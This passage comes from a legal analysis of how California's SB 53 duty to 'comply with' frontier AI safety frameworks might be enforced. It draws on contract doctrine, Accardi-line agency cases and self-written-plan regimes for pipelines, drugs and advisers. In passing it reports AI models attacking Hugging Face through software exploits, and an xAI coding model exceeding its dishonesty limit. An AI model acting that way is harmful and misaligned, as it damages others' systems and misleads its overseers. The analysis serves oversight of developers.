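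California courts also consider outside evidence about a contract if its words can reasonably bear the meaning the evidence supports. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. G.W. Thomas Drayage* (1968), a contractor promised a utility that it would pay for property damage, then damaged the utility's own turbine. The California Supreme Court let the contractor offer evidence that the promise covered only other people's property. OpenAI could similarly offer drafts from 2025 in which its staff tied the misalignment safeguards to autonomy. But the evidence in the turbine case was about what both sides understood. The public never saw OpenAI's drafts, and courts usually give little weight to an intention that one side kept to itself.

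A court might also look at past practice. In contract cases, how the parties behaved before the dispute is often good evidence of what they meant. OpenAI's reading would be more believable if it had openly released several models rated High for cybersecurity without misalignment safeguards, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first. OpenAI later applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, but by then it had announced its preferred reading. One company's practice is also weaker evidence than that of two parties with opposing interests, because no opposing party has agreed to it.

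OpenAI's past practice could even count against it. In the FGF, OpenAI cites, as examples of its caution, cases where it treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A court might ask why it did not do the same with autonomy.

If a contract is still uncertain after all this, courts can read it against the party that drafted it. California's Civil Code directs them to interpret the language "most strongly against the party who caused the uncertainty to exist". The usual reason is that the drafter could have written more clearly and the other side had no chance to. That reason applies even more strongly to a framework than to most contracts, because the developer alone chooses the wording.

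The main argument against reading doubts against the developer is that courts often read penalty laws narrowly so that people have fair notice of what is illegal, but that practice protects people from the government's unclear writing, and here the unclear writing is the developer's own. A better objection is that reading doubts against the drafter penalizes a company for attempting detailed commitments, while a company that promises almost nothing faces little risk. This is a real drawback, although a developer that notices an ambiguity can fix it at any time by amending the framework. Reading doubts against the drafter is also only a tiebreaker, so a judge who agreed with Calvin that the sentence was clear would not need it.

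### Deference to the author

A doctrine in American administrative law would help OpenAI much more. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a case about overtime pay for police officers, the US Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's interpretation of its own regulation because it was not plainly wrong. By analogy, OpenAI could argue that the legislature let it write the framework, so a court should accept any reasonable interpretation OpenAI gives.

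The Supreme Court narrowed this deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, won disability benefits from 2006 but wanted them backdated to his first claim in the 1980s. His case depended on whether some service records were "relevant" under a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. A lower court had deferred to the department. The Supreme Court kept *Auer* by five votes to four, but sent Kisor's case back because the lower court had deferred too quickly. Justice Kagan explained that a court should defer only if:

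- the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has used all the ordinary tools of interpretation;
- the agency's reading is reasonable;
- it is the agency's official position;
- it draws on the agency's expertise;
- it reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment, and is not a convenient position for a lawsuit or an unfair surprise.

The lower court then decided that "relevant" was not ambiguous after all, and ruled against Kisor without deferring to anyone.

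OpenAI's note would have difficulty passing even this test. It was an official position and perhaps a reasonable one, but ordinary tools of interpretation resolve much of the ambiguity, and OpenAI announced its reading just when it needed it.

Kagan based deference on a presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in their own rules, partly because agencies have public responsibilities and answer to an elected president. This reasoning fits AI developers poorly because they answer to their owners, who profit from a release. An agency also usually interprets a rule that other people have to follow, whereas OpenAI would be interpreting a rule to decide whether OpenAI itself had broken it.

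Critics of *Auer*, eventually including Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, argued that it encourages agencies to write vague rules and settle their meaning later. A developer that faces penalties for violating its own framework would have an even stronger incentive to do this.

*Kisor* is also a federal case about federal agencies, and a suit under SB 53 would normally go to a California court. In *Yamaha Corporation v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the California Supreme Court said that courts should give an agency's interpretation more weight if the agency has relevant expertise and has been careful and consistent. A court that applied this approach to a developer could consider the developer's interpretation of its own framework without having to accept it.

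Courts sometimes defer to private organizations on what a document means. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts should defer to the administrator of an employee benefit plan if the plan gives the administrator power to interpret it. A developer might copy this by adding a clause that gives its safety panel final authority over what the framework means. A court would have good reason not to defer to the panel. Plan administrators have a legal duty to act in the members' interests, but developers have no such duty to the public, and the clause would come close to letting the developer decide whether it had broken the law. California has also banned clauses of this kind in life and disability insurance.

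### When technical judgment deserves weight

Resolving some ambiguities takes engineering knowledge. California's Civil Code directs courts to read technical words in a contract as people in the relevant profession usually understand them, and a developer's staff may know that usage better than anyone else in the case.

For example, one of the two tests for the Critical cybersecurity threshold requires a model to exploit previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached this threshold. But he told Nolan that the wording was open to dispute, because OpenAI might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Security experts could explain to a judge how their profession grades such flaws. OpenAI's experts could also testify,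 and their view would be more persuasive if they had written it down before a release depended on it.

One question about GPT-5.3-Codex was whether a phrase in one column of a table limited a sentence in the next column. A judge can decide that as well as an engineer can. Whether the model had long-range autonomy was a technical question, so a court should listen to OpenAI's experts on it, though their answer is less convincing because they had no robust test.

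### A clarification on the day of release

OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that benefited from it. The disputed sentence is about internal deployment, and the system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as one of the models OpenAI had deployed internally. If the critics' reading is correct and that use was "large-scale", a term OpenAI did not define, OpenAI was breaking its commitment before it published the clarification.

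OpenAI had also had time to check its wording. Its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicted that models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach that threshold. The company therefore had good reason to read the row of its own table that described what a High rating required. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

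On the other hand, OpenAI disclosed its reading of the sentence before the Midas Project accused it of anything, and a company trying to hide a violation probably wouldn't have drawn attention to it. The disclosure would help OpenAI if the state accused it of misleading the public. It helps less with the duty to follow the framework, which applies even to departures the company discloses.

The note is good evidence of what OpenAI thought in February 2026, but only weak evidence of what it meant when it wrote the table in April 2025. Older records would be more useful, such as 2025 guidance instructing the Safety Advisory Group to check for autonomy before requiring misalignment safeguards. Without them, a court might conclude that the note changed the framework instead of explaining it, and an amendment would not excuse what OpenAI had already done. If OpenAI had published the same paragraph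 in December, a judge would have had less reason to suspect that OpenAI wrote it to fit the model, and critics would have had two months to object.

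## The rule that government agencies must follow their own rules

American courts generally hold a government agency to a rule it wrote for itself until the agency changes it, even if no law required the rule. Lawyers call this the Accardi doctrine, after a deportation case from 1954. The doctrine does not apply to AI companies, but a court asked to enforce a developer's framework could learn from the many cases about agencies that broke their own rules when a text binds its author and which departures judges allow.

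### Officials who ignored their own procedures

Joseph Accardi was born in Italy and entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that the government could deport him, but asked it to suspend the deportation. Congress had given the Attorney General discretion over such requests, and the Attorney General had delegated it by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals. He appointed the Board's members, could remove them, and could review their decisions. In October 1952, six months before the Board turned Accardi down, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that the Justice Department had sent the Board a confidential list of 100 such people, including him.

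In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court held five to four that Accardi should get a new hearing before the Board of Immigration Appeals if he could prove that the Attorney General had prejudged his case. Justice Clark wrote that the regulations required the Board to use its own judgment, and that the Attorney General could not dictate its decision "as long as the regulations remain operative". Clark stressed that the Court was reviewing only whether the Board had used its discretion, not how. Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the Board was part of the Attorney General's office and that Congress had given the discretion to the Attorney General alone. He saw nothing unlawful in a superior influencing his staff.

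A chief executive accused of pressuring a safety panel would probably make much the same argument. The majority answered that the Attorney General could have kept these decisions to himself, but had made rules that gave the Board the first decision. If a developer's framework promises an independent recommendation from a panel before each release, an executive who tells the panel what to recommend would break that promise, even if the framework gives her the final decision.

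Accardi got his chance to prove the allegation but failed. In *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955), the Court accepted testimony that there had been no list and that only one Board member definitely knew the deportation program covered Accardi. Justice Black, dissenting, could not believe that the Board was unaware of what the Attorney General wanted. A claim that a superior dictated a decision is hard to prove when the main witnesses work for him.

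The Court went further in *Service v. Dulles* (1957). The State Department's loyalty board had repeatedly cleared John Service, a diplomat. In December 1951, a separate board at the Civil Service Commission found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him the same day without studying the record himself. A statute allowed Acheson to dismiss any diplomat "in his absolute discretion". The Court still held the dismissal invalid, because Acheson had not followed the procedure in the department's own rules. Justice Harlan acknowledged that no law had obliged Acheson to accept such demanding rules, but held that Acheson could not disregard them "so long as the Regulations remained unchanged".

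The State Department had revised those rules while Service's case was under way, and he did not learn of the new text until after his dismissal. He argued that the old rules applied, and the government argued for the new ones. Harlan did not have to choose between them, because Acheson had broken both versions. The same dispute could arise if a developer amended its framework without publishing the change.

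William Vitarelli worked for the Interior Department as an education specialist in Palau. The department could have dismissed him at any time without a reason. Instead, it accused him of sympathetic association with Communists and held a hearing under its rules for security cases. Those rules required specific charges, relevant questions and a chance to cross-examine any informant who was not confidential. Officials asked Vitarelli about organizations that the charges did not mention, and asked his witnesses whether he was religious. They also questioned him about a named informant's claim that he had described a colleague's house purchase as "bourgeois", but they did not call the informant to testify.

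In *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959), the Supreme Court held that William Vitarelli was entitled to his job back because the Interior Department had broken its own rules when it dismissed him on security grounds in 1954. The department remained free to dismiss him lawfully later. In 1956, during the lawsuit, it had given him a revised notice of dismissal that omitted the security charges but kept the 1954 date. Five justices treated this notice as a correction to his file. The other four thought it dismissed him from 1956, but agreed that it could not take effect from 1954. Similarly, a developer that broke its framework should not be able to excuse the breach by backdating a new version.

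Courts still apply the rule. In *Reuters Ltd. v. FCC*, Judge Starr of the federal appeals court in Washington called it "venerable" and ruled that the Federal Communications Commission had broken it.

### Where the duty comes from

The Supreme Court has never settled why an agency must follow its own rules. Merrill (2006), in *The Accardi Principle*, found that the justices had hinted at three different theories and left many questions about the doctrine unanswered. Judges and lawyers have looked for its foundation in several places:

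- **Due process:** The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without fair procedures. On this view, people are entitled to the protections that an agency has adopted for them.
- **The legal force of delegated rules:** Congress can give an agency power to make regulations, and a valid regulation is law for the agency as well as for everyone else. In *Accardi*, Clark described the immigration regulations as having "the force and effect of law".
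- **Protection from arbitrary action:** The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main federal statute on how agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside arbitrary ones. An agency that follows a rule for one person and ignores it for the next, without explanation, looks arbitrary.

The choice matters most when an agency breaks a rule that no statute required. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a taxpayer named Caceres offered bribes to an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agent, who secretly recorded their meetings. The IRS manual required the Justice Department's approval for such recordings except in emergencies. The IRS treated two of the meetings as emergencies, but the lower courts found that its own scheduling had caused the urgency. The government accepted that it had broken the rule, and Caceres asked the courts to exclude the recordings from his trial.

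In United States v. Caceres (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that the IRS had made without the approval its own rules required. Justice Stevens reasoned that neither the Constitution nor a statute required the IRS to have this rule, and that Caceres had not relied on it. The Administrative Procedure Act did not help Caceres either, because he wanted to keep evidence out of a criminal trial, not to set aside an agency's decision. Stevens added in a footnote that this did not necessarily mean the IRS had no duty to obey its rules.

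Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought due process required the government to obey rules that protect individuals, whether or not anyone had relied on them. If reliance were necessary, he argued, an agency could free itself from a rule by always ignoring it, since nobody can reasonably rely on a rule that officials never follow.

Merrill proposed restating the doctrine around "legislative" rules, which an agency makes under a power to make law. Courts would enforce them through the APA and the Due Process Clause. In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998), a federal trial court held that a person who sues under the doctrine relies on the general principle that the law binds the government, but that the claim normally arises under the broken regulation, not the Constitution.

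Of the legal foundations for the agency rule, the theory that delegated rules have legal force best fits a developer's framework. The Due Process Clause restrains governments, and the APA governs federal agencies. The delegation theory instead depends on whether a legislature gave a text legal force, and California's legislature did so when it ordered developers to "comply with" their frameworks.

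### How far a developer resembles an agency

A voluntary promise can bind its author if the law attaches consequences to it. In *Service*, Acheson did not have to adopt a procedure for dismissing diplomats, but the Court held him to the one he adopted. *Service* and *Vitarelli* therefore answer a developer who argues that skipping an outside biosecurity test cannot violate SB 53 because SB 53 never required the test.

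The attorney general's position is stronger than Caceres's was. Stevens wrote that a court's duty to enforce a regulation is "most evident" when the Constitution or federal law mandates compliance. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, while no statute required the IRS to comply with its manual. The contrast is imperfect because Stevens also asked whether the law required the IRS to adopt any particular procedure, and SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard. Still, the state would not need the Accardi doctrine to show that developers have a duty to comply, and would use the cases only to argue about what that duty requires.

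Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Courts hold agencies to their rules partly because officials can deport people or take away their jobs, and the law is supposed to control that power. A developer has no such authority over the public, and a private company can ordinarily break its own policies unless they are part of a contract. *Wilkinson* is closer to a developer's situation because it involved a nominally private corporation. But Congress had created that corporation, and the court's presumption in favor of judicial review covered bodies that Congress had empowered to make regulations with the force of law, a power OpenAI does not have.

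Agencies also adopt many regulations through "notice and comment", in which they publish a draft and consider the public's objections, while developers write their frameworks privately. This difference is a poor reason to treat a framework as less binding, because the rules that bound the agencies in *Service* and *Vitarelli* were personnel rules, which Congress exempts from notice and comment.

The difference between an agency and a developer matters more when either wants to change its own rules. An agency that adopted a regulation through notice and comment generally has to use the same process to repeal it, which can take years. A developer can rewrite its framework in an afternoon and publish its reasons within 30 days. Being bound by a rule until you amend it therefore constrains a developer much less than it constrains most regulators.

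Accardi, Service and Vitarelli each had a personal stake and could point to a procedure that would have protected them. If a developer skips a biosecurity test, the danger falls on the public, and no individual can demand the test for his or her own benefit. A court applying SB 53 would have to consider the purpose of a commitment without an injured person in front of it.

The remedies also differ. A court can cancel an agency's decision and make the agency start again, but SB 53 provides for a financial penalty and does not void a model's release. If the developer has published the model's weights, no court order could recall every copy. But a judge can adjust a penalty to the seriousness of the breach, and so has less reason to overlook a violation than the Court had in *Caceres*. There the Court had to either admit the recordings or exclude them, and excluding them might have helped a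 man who had offered bribes.

### Binding rules and internal guidance

An agency usually has regulations, which bind it, and manuals that tell its employees how to do their jobs. In June 1974, a woman named Hansen asked a Social Security representative whether she could receive benefits as the mother of a dead man's child. He wrongly told her she could not. Under the agency's Claims Manual, he should have recommended a written application, as for anyone unsure about eligibility, but he did not. Hansen applied about a year later, after learning she was eligible, and sued for the benefits she had missed.

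In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled against Hansen, holding that the manual "has no legal force" and did not bind the agency. The manual was a 13-volume handbook for thousands of employees, and the Court did not want every minor mistake by an employee to cost the government money. But Hansen had argued that the representative's mistakes should stop the agency from insisting on a written application, so the Court was not deciding whether a manual could ever matter.

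Lower courts have disagreed about another Social Security manual, HALLEX, which guides the agency's judges and staff. Gray (2014) reported that two federal appeals courts refuse to enforce it at all. A third accepts that HALLEX lacks the force of law, but lets courts consider whether a violation prejudiced the person claiming benefits.

*Hansen* supports a narrow view of what binds an AI developer. Suppose a framework promises a biosecurity evaluation before each release, and the company's laboratory handbook divides that evaluation into 60 steps. If a technician forgets a step, such as photographing a sample, the developer has broken its framework only if the omission was so serious that no real evaluation took place. The narrow view benefits both safety and the company, because scientists can write thorough instructions without asking a lawyer to approve every line.

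A developer could try to extend this argument to the framework itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, puts its safeguards under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If that document were its statutory framework, OpenAI might argue that guidelines are only guidance. That argument would be reasonable for a sentence that gives advice, but weak for one that begins with "Require", as the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards does. Just as an agency can choose whether to put an instruction in a regulation or a manual, a developer can choose whether to put a commitment in its framework or its internal documents. Once a firm commitment is in the framework, the adherence duty applies, whatever the heading.

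### Departures that do no harm

Even a published regulation may contain details that an agency can relax. American Farm Lines, a federation of farming cooperatives, wanted temporary permission to haul military freight. Under the Interstate Commerce Commission's rules, the application needed a supporting statement with at least 11 items of information. The Defense Department supplied one but left out the dates on which it had approached other carriers and a full list of those that had failed or refused to do the work. The Commission granted permission anyway, and rival carriers sued.

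In *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with the Interstate Commerce Commission. Justice Douglas wrote that the rules existed mainly to give the Commission the information it needed, so it could relax them unless doing so caused the competing carriers "substantial prejudice". He found no such prejudice, since the carriers had filed 156 pages of replies. Douglas distinguished *Vitarelli*, where the rules protected an individual, and *Accardi*, where the regulations required a body to exercise independent judgment and it allegedly failed to do so.

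Some provisions in a framework resemble the Commission's list. If a framework requires every test report to give the testers' job titles and one report omits them, the executives can still make a sound decision. A promise that a safety panel will assess each model is closer to the rule in *Accardi*. A developer that skips the panel should not be able to excuse itself by arguing that the panel would have approved the release. Likewise, Vitarelli did not have to show that a proper hearing would have saved his job, even though the department could have dismissed him without a hearing.

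Since a framework protects no particular person, a court would need another way to decide whether a departure was harmless. It could ask whether the developer removed a check on a dangerous model or kept important information from officials or the public. Under this test, finishing the cyberattack evaluation two days late would be harmless unless the developer had already released the model. In that case, the delay would not be harmless even if the results were reassuring, because the developer would have taken a risk it had promised to measure first.

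The agency cases only weakly support enforcing every deadline exactly. Courts have used the Accardi doctrine to hold agencies to deadlines in their own regulations, but Mastrodimos (2023) argued that Supreme Court precedent does not justify this and proposed a different legal basis. California's attorney general would do better to rely on the words "comply with" than on these cases.

*American Farm Lines* gives some support to the view that a harmless departure from a rule is not a violation, and so to reading "comply with" as "substantially comply with." But the Interstate Commerce Commission had authority to relax its procedural rules in a particular case, and SB 53 gives developers no comparable power to waive their commitments. A developer that could waive its commitments without disclosing it would have little reason to amend them publicly.

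*Caceres* is therefore a better model. The government conceded that the IRS had broken its rule, and the Court considered the lack of harm when deciding the remedy. Under SB 53, a judge could similarly find that the late evaluation violated the framework and impose a very small penalty.

Stevens also had a practical reason for avoiding harsh remedies. The IRS controlled the content of its rules, so if courts excluded evidence after every mistake, it might respond with "fewer and less protective regulations", or with rules worded as mere requests. He thought it better to have good rules and tolerate occasional errors. AI developers have the same incentive to write less, although SB 53 stops them from abandoning their frameworks. Small penalties for harmless breaches would weaken that incentive but not remove it, because a developer could still fear the publicity of losing a case.

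## Industries where companies must follow plans they wrote themselves

American regulators required companies to write and follow their own rules decades before frontier AI frameworks existed. Pipeline operators, drug manufacturers and investment advisers are all subject to such requirements, which are often as brief as SB 53's "comply with". How officials have enforced these requirements is a useful guide to what California's adherence duty could mean in practice.

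Scholars call this approach management-based regulation, a term from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). To prevent food poisoning, for example, a regulator makes each meat plant find the hazards in its own process and write a plan to control them, instead of requiring a particular machine or setting a maximum level of bacteria in the meat. American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant sets its own limits and records whether it stays within them. It doesn't need approval for its plan, but government inspectors can read the plan and the records.

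Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach worked best where companies differ from one another and regulators cannot easily measure the harm they want to prevent. Frontier AI meets the second condition, because nobody can measure how much a particular release raised the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why a duty to follow plans can discourage planning

Some laws of this kind require only a plan. Massachusetts makes companies that use toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans anyway, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

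Coglianese and Lazer used a simple model to work out when a regulator needs to require more. In the model, a company learns only after planning whether it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan. Without any regulation, the company plans if it expects the gain to exceed the cost of planning, and carries out the plan if there turns out to be a gain. If it expects planning to be worthwhile but then finds that carrying out the plan would bring a loss, it will write the plan and not follow it, so the regulator has to enforce it.

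AI developers before 2026 fit this case fairly well. They wrote frameworks voluntarily, so they must have thought it worthwhile, perhaps for their reputations. But a framework might call for delaying a profitable release by a month, and the delay would mostly benefit other people.

Enforcing plans can discourage companies from writing them. Suppose a company thinks planning has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, and otherwise will find nothing. Planning is worth $100,000 to the company, before the cost of planning itself. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that would help only the public, and that a regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the company won't plan.

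Lawyers who advise developers to keep their frameworks vague are responding to the same incentive. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that a law requiring companies to carry out their plans also needs to set at least some requirements for how they plan. The regulator also needs to see how the company planned, employ people who can judge whether the plan fits the evidence, and check whether the company carried it out.

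### Pipelines: "prepare and follow"

Section 192.605 of the federal gas pipeline rules, *Procedural manual for operations, maintenance, and emergencies* (2018), requires each operator to "prepare and follow for each pipeline, a manual of written procedures". The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has almost identical wording in Section 195.402, which covers pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids.

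The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator, interprets "follow" literally and tells its staff in its *Operations & Maintenance Enforcement Guidance* (2017) that an operator's written procedures "are enforced as a regulation". For example, Williams Gas Pipeline had a procedure that prohibited using composite sleeves, a kind of wrapping, to repair leaks, cracks or flawed welds. The company used them for such repairs anyway, and in 2010 PHMSA found that Williams had violated section 192.605 by not following its own procedure.

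A more serious case began on July 25, 2010, when an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident summary, *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), Enbridge did not discover the break for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice, which released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled. Enbridge's own procedures required control-room staff to shut a line down if they could not explain its condition within ten minutes, but the board found that staff had grown used to ignoring the limit. PHMSA proposed a record fine of $3.7 million, as the *Oil & Gas Journal* (2012) reported, and Enbridge paid it. The fine covered failures to follow procedures as well as other violations.

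A company can face a penalty for breaking its own plan even if it meets the federal minimum. PHMSA's predecessor agency took this position in 1990, when it considered whether workers who shut off gas at customers' meters had to take drug tests. It decided that any task in an operator's plan is a regulated task, even if the federal rules don't otherwise cover it, "because compliance with the plan is mandatory".

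PHMSA still holds this position but doesn't always insist on a penalty. Under its *Pipeline Safety Enforcement Procedures* (2025), when an operator fails to follow its own procedure but does more than the regulations require, the regional director may cite it for a violation, send a warning letter, or take no action if what the operator did instead was safer. These are instructions to staff and not law, but they are a natural reading of the word "follow".

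By the same reasoning, a developer that promises twelve tests under a statute that requires none could be penalized for running eleven. A sensible attorney general might decline to pursue the case if the developer had replaced the twelfth test with a better one.

Pipeline operators must also meet standards they did not write. PHMSA cites a 2006 order against Northern Natural Gas for the principle that an operator can follow its own procedures and still break the law if it fails to take the action the regulations require. SB 53 has no comparable safety standard for a developer that follows a weak framework.

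### What a pipeline regulator can do about a vague plan

PHMSA can also act against a manual that commits the operator to too little. After giving the operator notice and a chance for a hearing, it can order changes "as necessary to provide a reasonable level of safety". Its staff start this process by sending a Notice of Amendment. The grounds PHMSA lists for sending one include procedures that only repeat or paraphrase the regulation, and instructions so vague or general that they offer "little or no practical or meaningful guidance".

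Several frontier AI frameworks might not pass that test. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limits with "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". A regulator with PHMSA's powers could ask xAI who makes that judgment, what evidence they must have, and which results would stop a release. California's attorney general could only argue that xAI had failed to write a framework at all.

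But courts do not always let PHMSA replace an operator's judgment with its own. In March 2013, ExxonMobil's Pegasus pipeline burst near Mayflower, Arkansas, and spilled several thousand barrels of oil. Federal rules required operators to "consider" certain risk factors when they scheduled inspections. ExxonMobil had studied four times whether the pipe's old welded seams were likely to fail, using a method from a report that federal pipeline regulators had commissioned, and each time it decided that they weren't. PHMSA found this unreasonable, partly because eleven seams had failed during pressure testing in 2005 and 2006. It fined ExxonMobil about $2.6 million for nine violations.

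In *ExxonMobil Pipeline Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (2017), Judge Elrod of a federal appeals court threw out five of the nine findings that the pipeline regulator, PHMSA, had made against ExxonMobil. The rule required operators to consider the risk factors, and ExxonMobil had considered them carefully. PHMSA asked the court to defer to its interpretation of the rule, but Elrod refused because the word "consider" was not ambiguous. She upheld a separate finding under a rule requiring operators to establish and implement a program for managing pipeline risks, but told PHMSA to reconsider the penalty.

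The case was about a word in a regulation, but a judge would probably read it the same way in a framework. A developer that promises to "consider" whether a model could help terrorists would keep its promise by thinking carefully about the question, even if its answer was disastrously wrong.

### Drugs: record and justify every departure

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug manufacturers to have written production procedures. Under section 211.100 of its rules, employees must follow those procedures and document each step as they perform it. Any deviation must be "recorded and justified." The manufacturer's quality control unit must approve the procedures and any changes to them.

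The section makes no exception for procedures that are stricter than the FDA's other rules. If a company's procedure says to mix a powder for 20 minutes, its workers must mix for 20 minutes or record why they didn't, even though no regulation sets a mixing time. The consequences can be severe, because under federal law a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

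An FDA rule requires drug manufacturers to write and follow a program for testing stored samples at intervals to find out how long a drug lasts. Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, was supposed to run some of these tests months apart, but ran most of them on the same day or within a few days of each other, then gave the FDA false dates. In 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to several felonies and agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. The plea also covered other manufacturing failures, so only part of that sum was for the testing violations.

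SB 53 has no equivalent of the FDA's rule on deviations. Under such a rule, scientists who replaced one of twelve promised tests with a newer one could record the change and their reasons, and an inspector could later judge those reasons. SB 53 may instead require the developer to amend its framework before making the change. The FDA's approach gives honest scientists more leeway, but it depends on somebody eventually reading their reasons.

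### Investment advisers: "adopt and implement"

Rule 206(4)-7 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires registered investment advisers to "adopt and implement written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violation" of the federal law on advisers. They must also review the policies every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

In November 2022, the SEC fined Goldman Sachs Asset Management $4 million under this rule. Goldman sold funds invested in companies it had chosen partly for their environmental and social records. Its policy required staff to complete a questionnaire about each company before selecting it, but they completed many of them afterwards and often relied on older research that the policy did not allow. The SEC also found that Goldman had no written policy for this research in one product for more than a year. Goldman settled without admitting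 or denying the findings.

Goldman paid a penalty for breaking a rule it had made for itself, since no law required it to use a questionnaire. Rule 206(4)-7 does not include the words "comply with", yet the SEC treated Goldman's repeated failure to follow its policy as a failure to "implement" it. If California courts read "implement" in SB 53 as broadly, a developer that kept ignoring its framework would breach both the duty to implement it and the duty to comply with it, though a single lapse might breach only the duty to comply. The SEC's reading has limited weight here because Goldman settled, so no judge had to decide whether it was right.

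The SEC can use the words "reasonably designed" to challenge a policy that is too weak to work, as well as a good policy that nobody follows. California's law does not require a framework to be reasonably designed to prevent a catastrophe.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to SB 53 in subject. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

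In the safety chapter, signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework and implementing the measures they describe in it. The code is more specific than SB 53 about what belongs in the framework. A signatory must define tiers of risk, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and say when it will run further evaluations during a model's development. OpenAI's and xAI's SB 53 frameworks refer to risk tiers for "systemic risk" categories, probably because of this code.

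The code also requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether they have followed their frameworks, to list any departures and the reasons for them, and to send the assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. California's law does not require a developer to report its own departures to anyone.

Departing from the framework does not automatically violate the AI Act, because the code is voluntary. But signatories rely on the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, so one that ignored its framework would have to show in some other way that it had adequately assessed and reduced its risks. European officials can therefore ask whether a model's risks are under control, not just whether the company followed its framework.

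Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these requirements. Through the AI Office, it can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model;
- make a company's offer to reduce a risk legally binding;
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

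The Commission said that for the first year it would work with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment, and would treat them as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into line. By December 2026, the AI Office had had its full powers for only four months, too little time to judge how strictly it will hold companies to their frameworks.

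### Five features compared

| Feature | SB 53 | Pipelines | Drugs | Advisers | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Ten topics, but no required thresholds or safeguards | Listed procedures, on top of federal safety standards | Procedures that assure the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity | Policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and evaluation points |
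| Official review of the plan | None | PHMSA can order changes | FDA reviews manufacturing methods before approving a new drug | SEC examiners can find policies inadequate | AI Office receives the full text, but does not approve it |
| Inspection | No routine inspection | Federal and state inspectors | FDA inspectors | SEC examiners | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Record-keeping | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Records needed to administer the procedures | A record of each step as workers perform it | Every policy in force in the past five years | Documentation for at least ten years after a model's release |
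| Control of changes | Publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Review at least once each calendar year | Quality control unit approves changes; staff justify deviations | Annual review | Log of changes and reasons; new text to the AI Office within five business days |

Regulators catch companies that break their own rules mainly through inspections and records. PHMSA tells its staff to collect a copy of the procedure and the operator's records, and to photograph what they find. Lacking the records needed to administer a procedure is itself a violation, so an operator can't avoid one by keeping no records. SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or generally require developers to keep records of their tests, so the state has less evidence.

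Official review stops companies from avoiding liability by promising very little. An agency can do this without approving every plan in advance. PHMSA and the SEC, for example, can both act when they find a weak plan. Minimum content requirements help here too, because reviewers need a standard for deciding that a plan is too weak. SB 53's ten topics give officials little basis for that decision.

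*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. So far, California has relied much more on trust, and less on verification, than regulators in these other industries. The report says the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

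Under SB 53, anyone can read the framework, which is an advantage the table leaves out. Pipeline operators and drug manufacturers don't normally publish their manuals, and the EU code requires only published summaries, and only when they are needed to manage the risks. Publication lets outsiders do some of an inspector's work. For example, they could see that xAI's coding model had failed to meet the company's limit on dishonesty because xAI had published both the limit and the score. But outsiders can't check a developer's compliance against test results it never reported.

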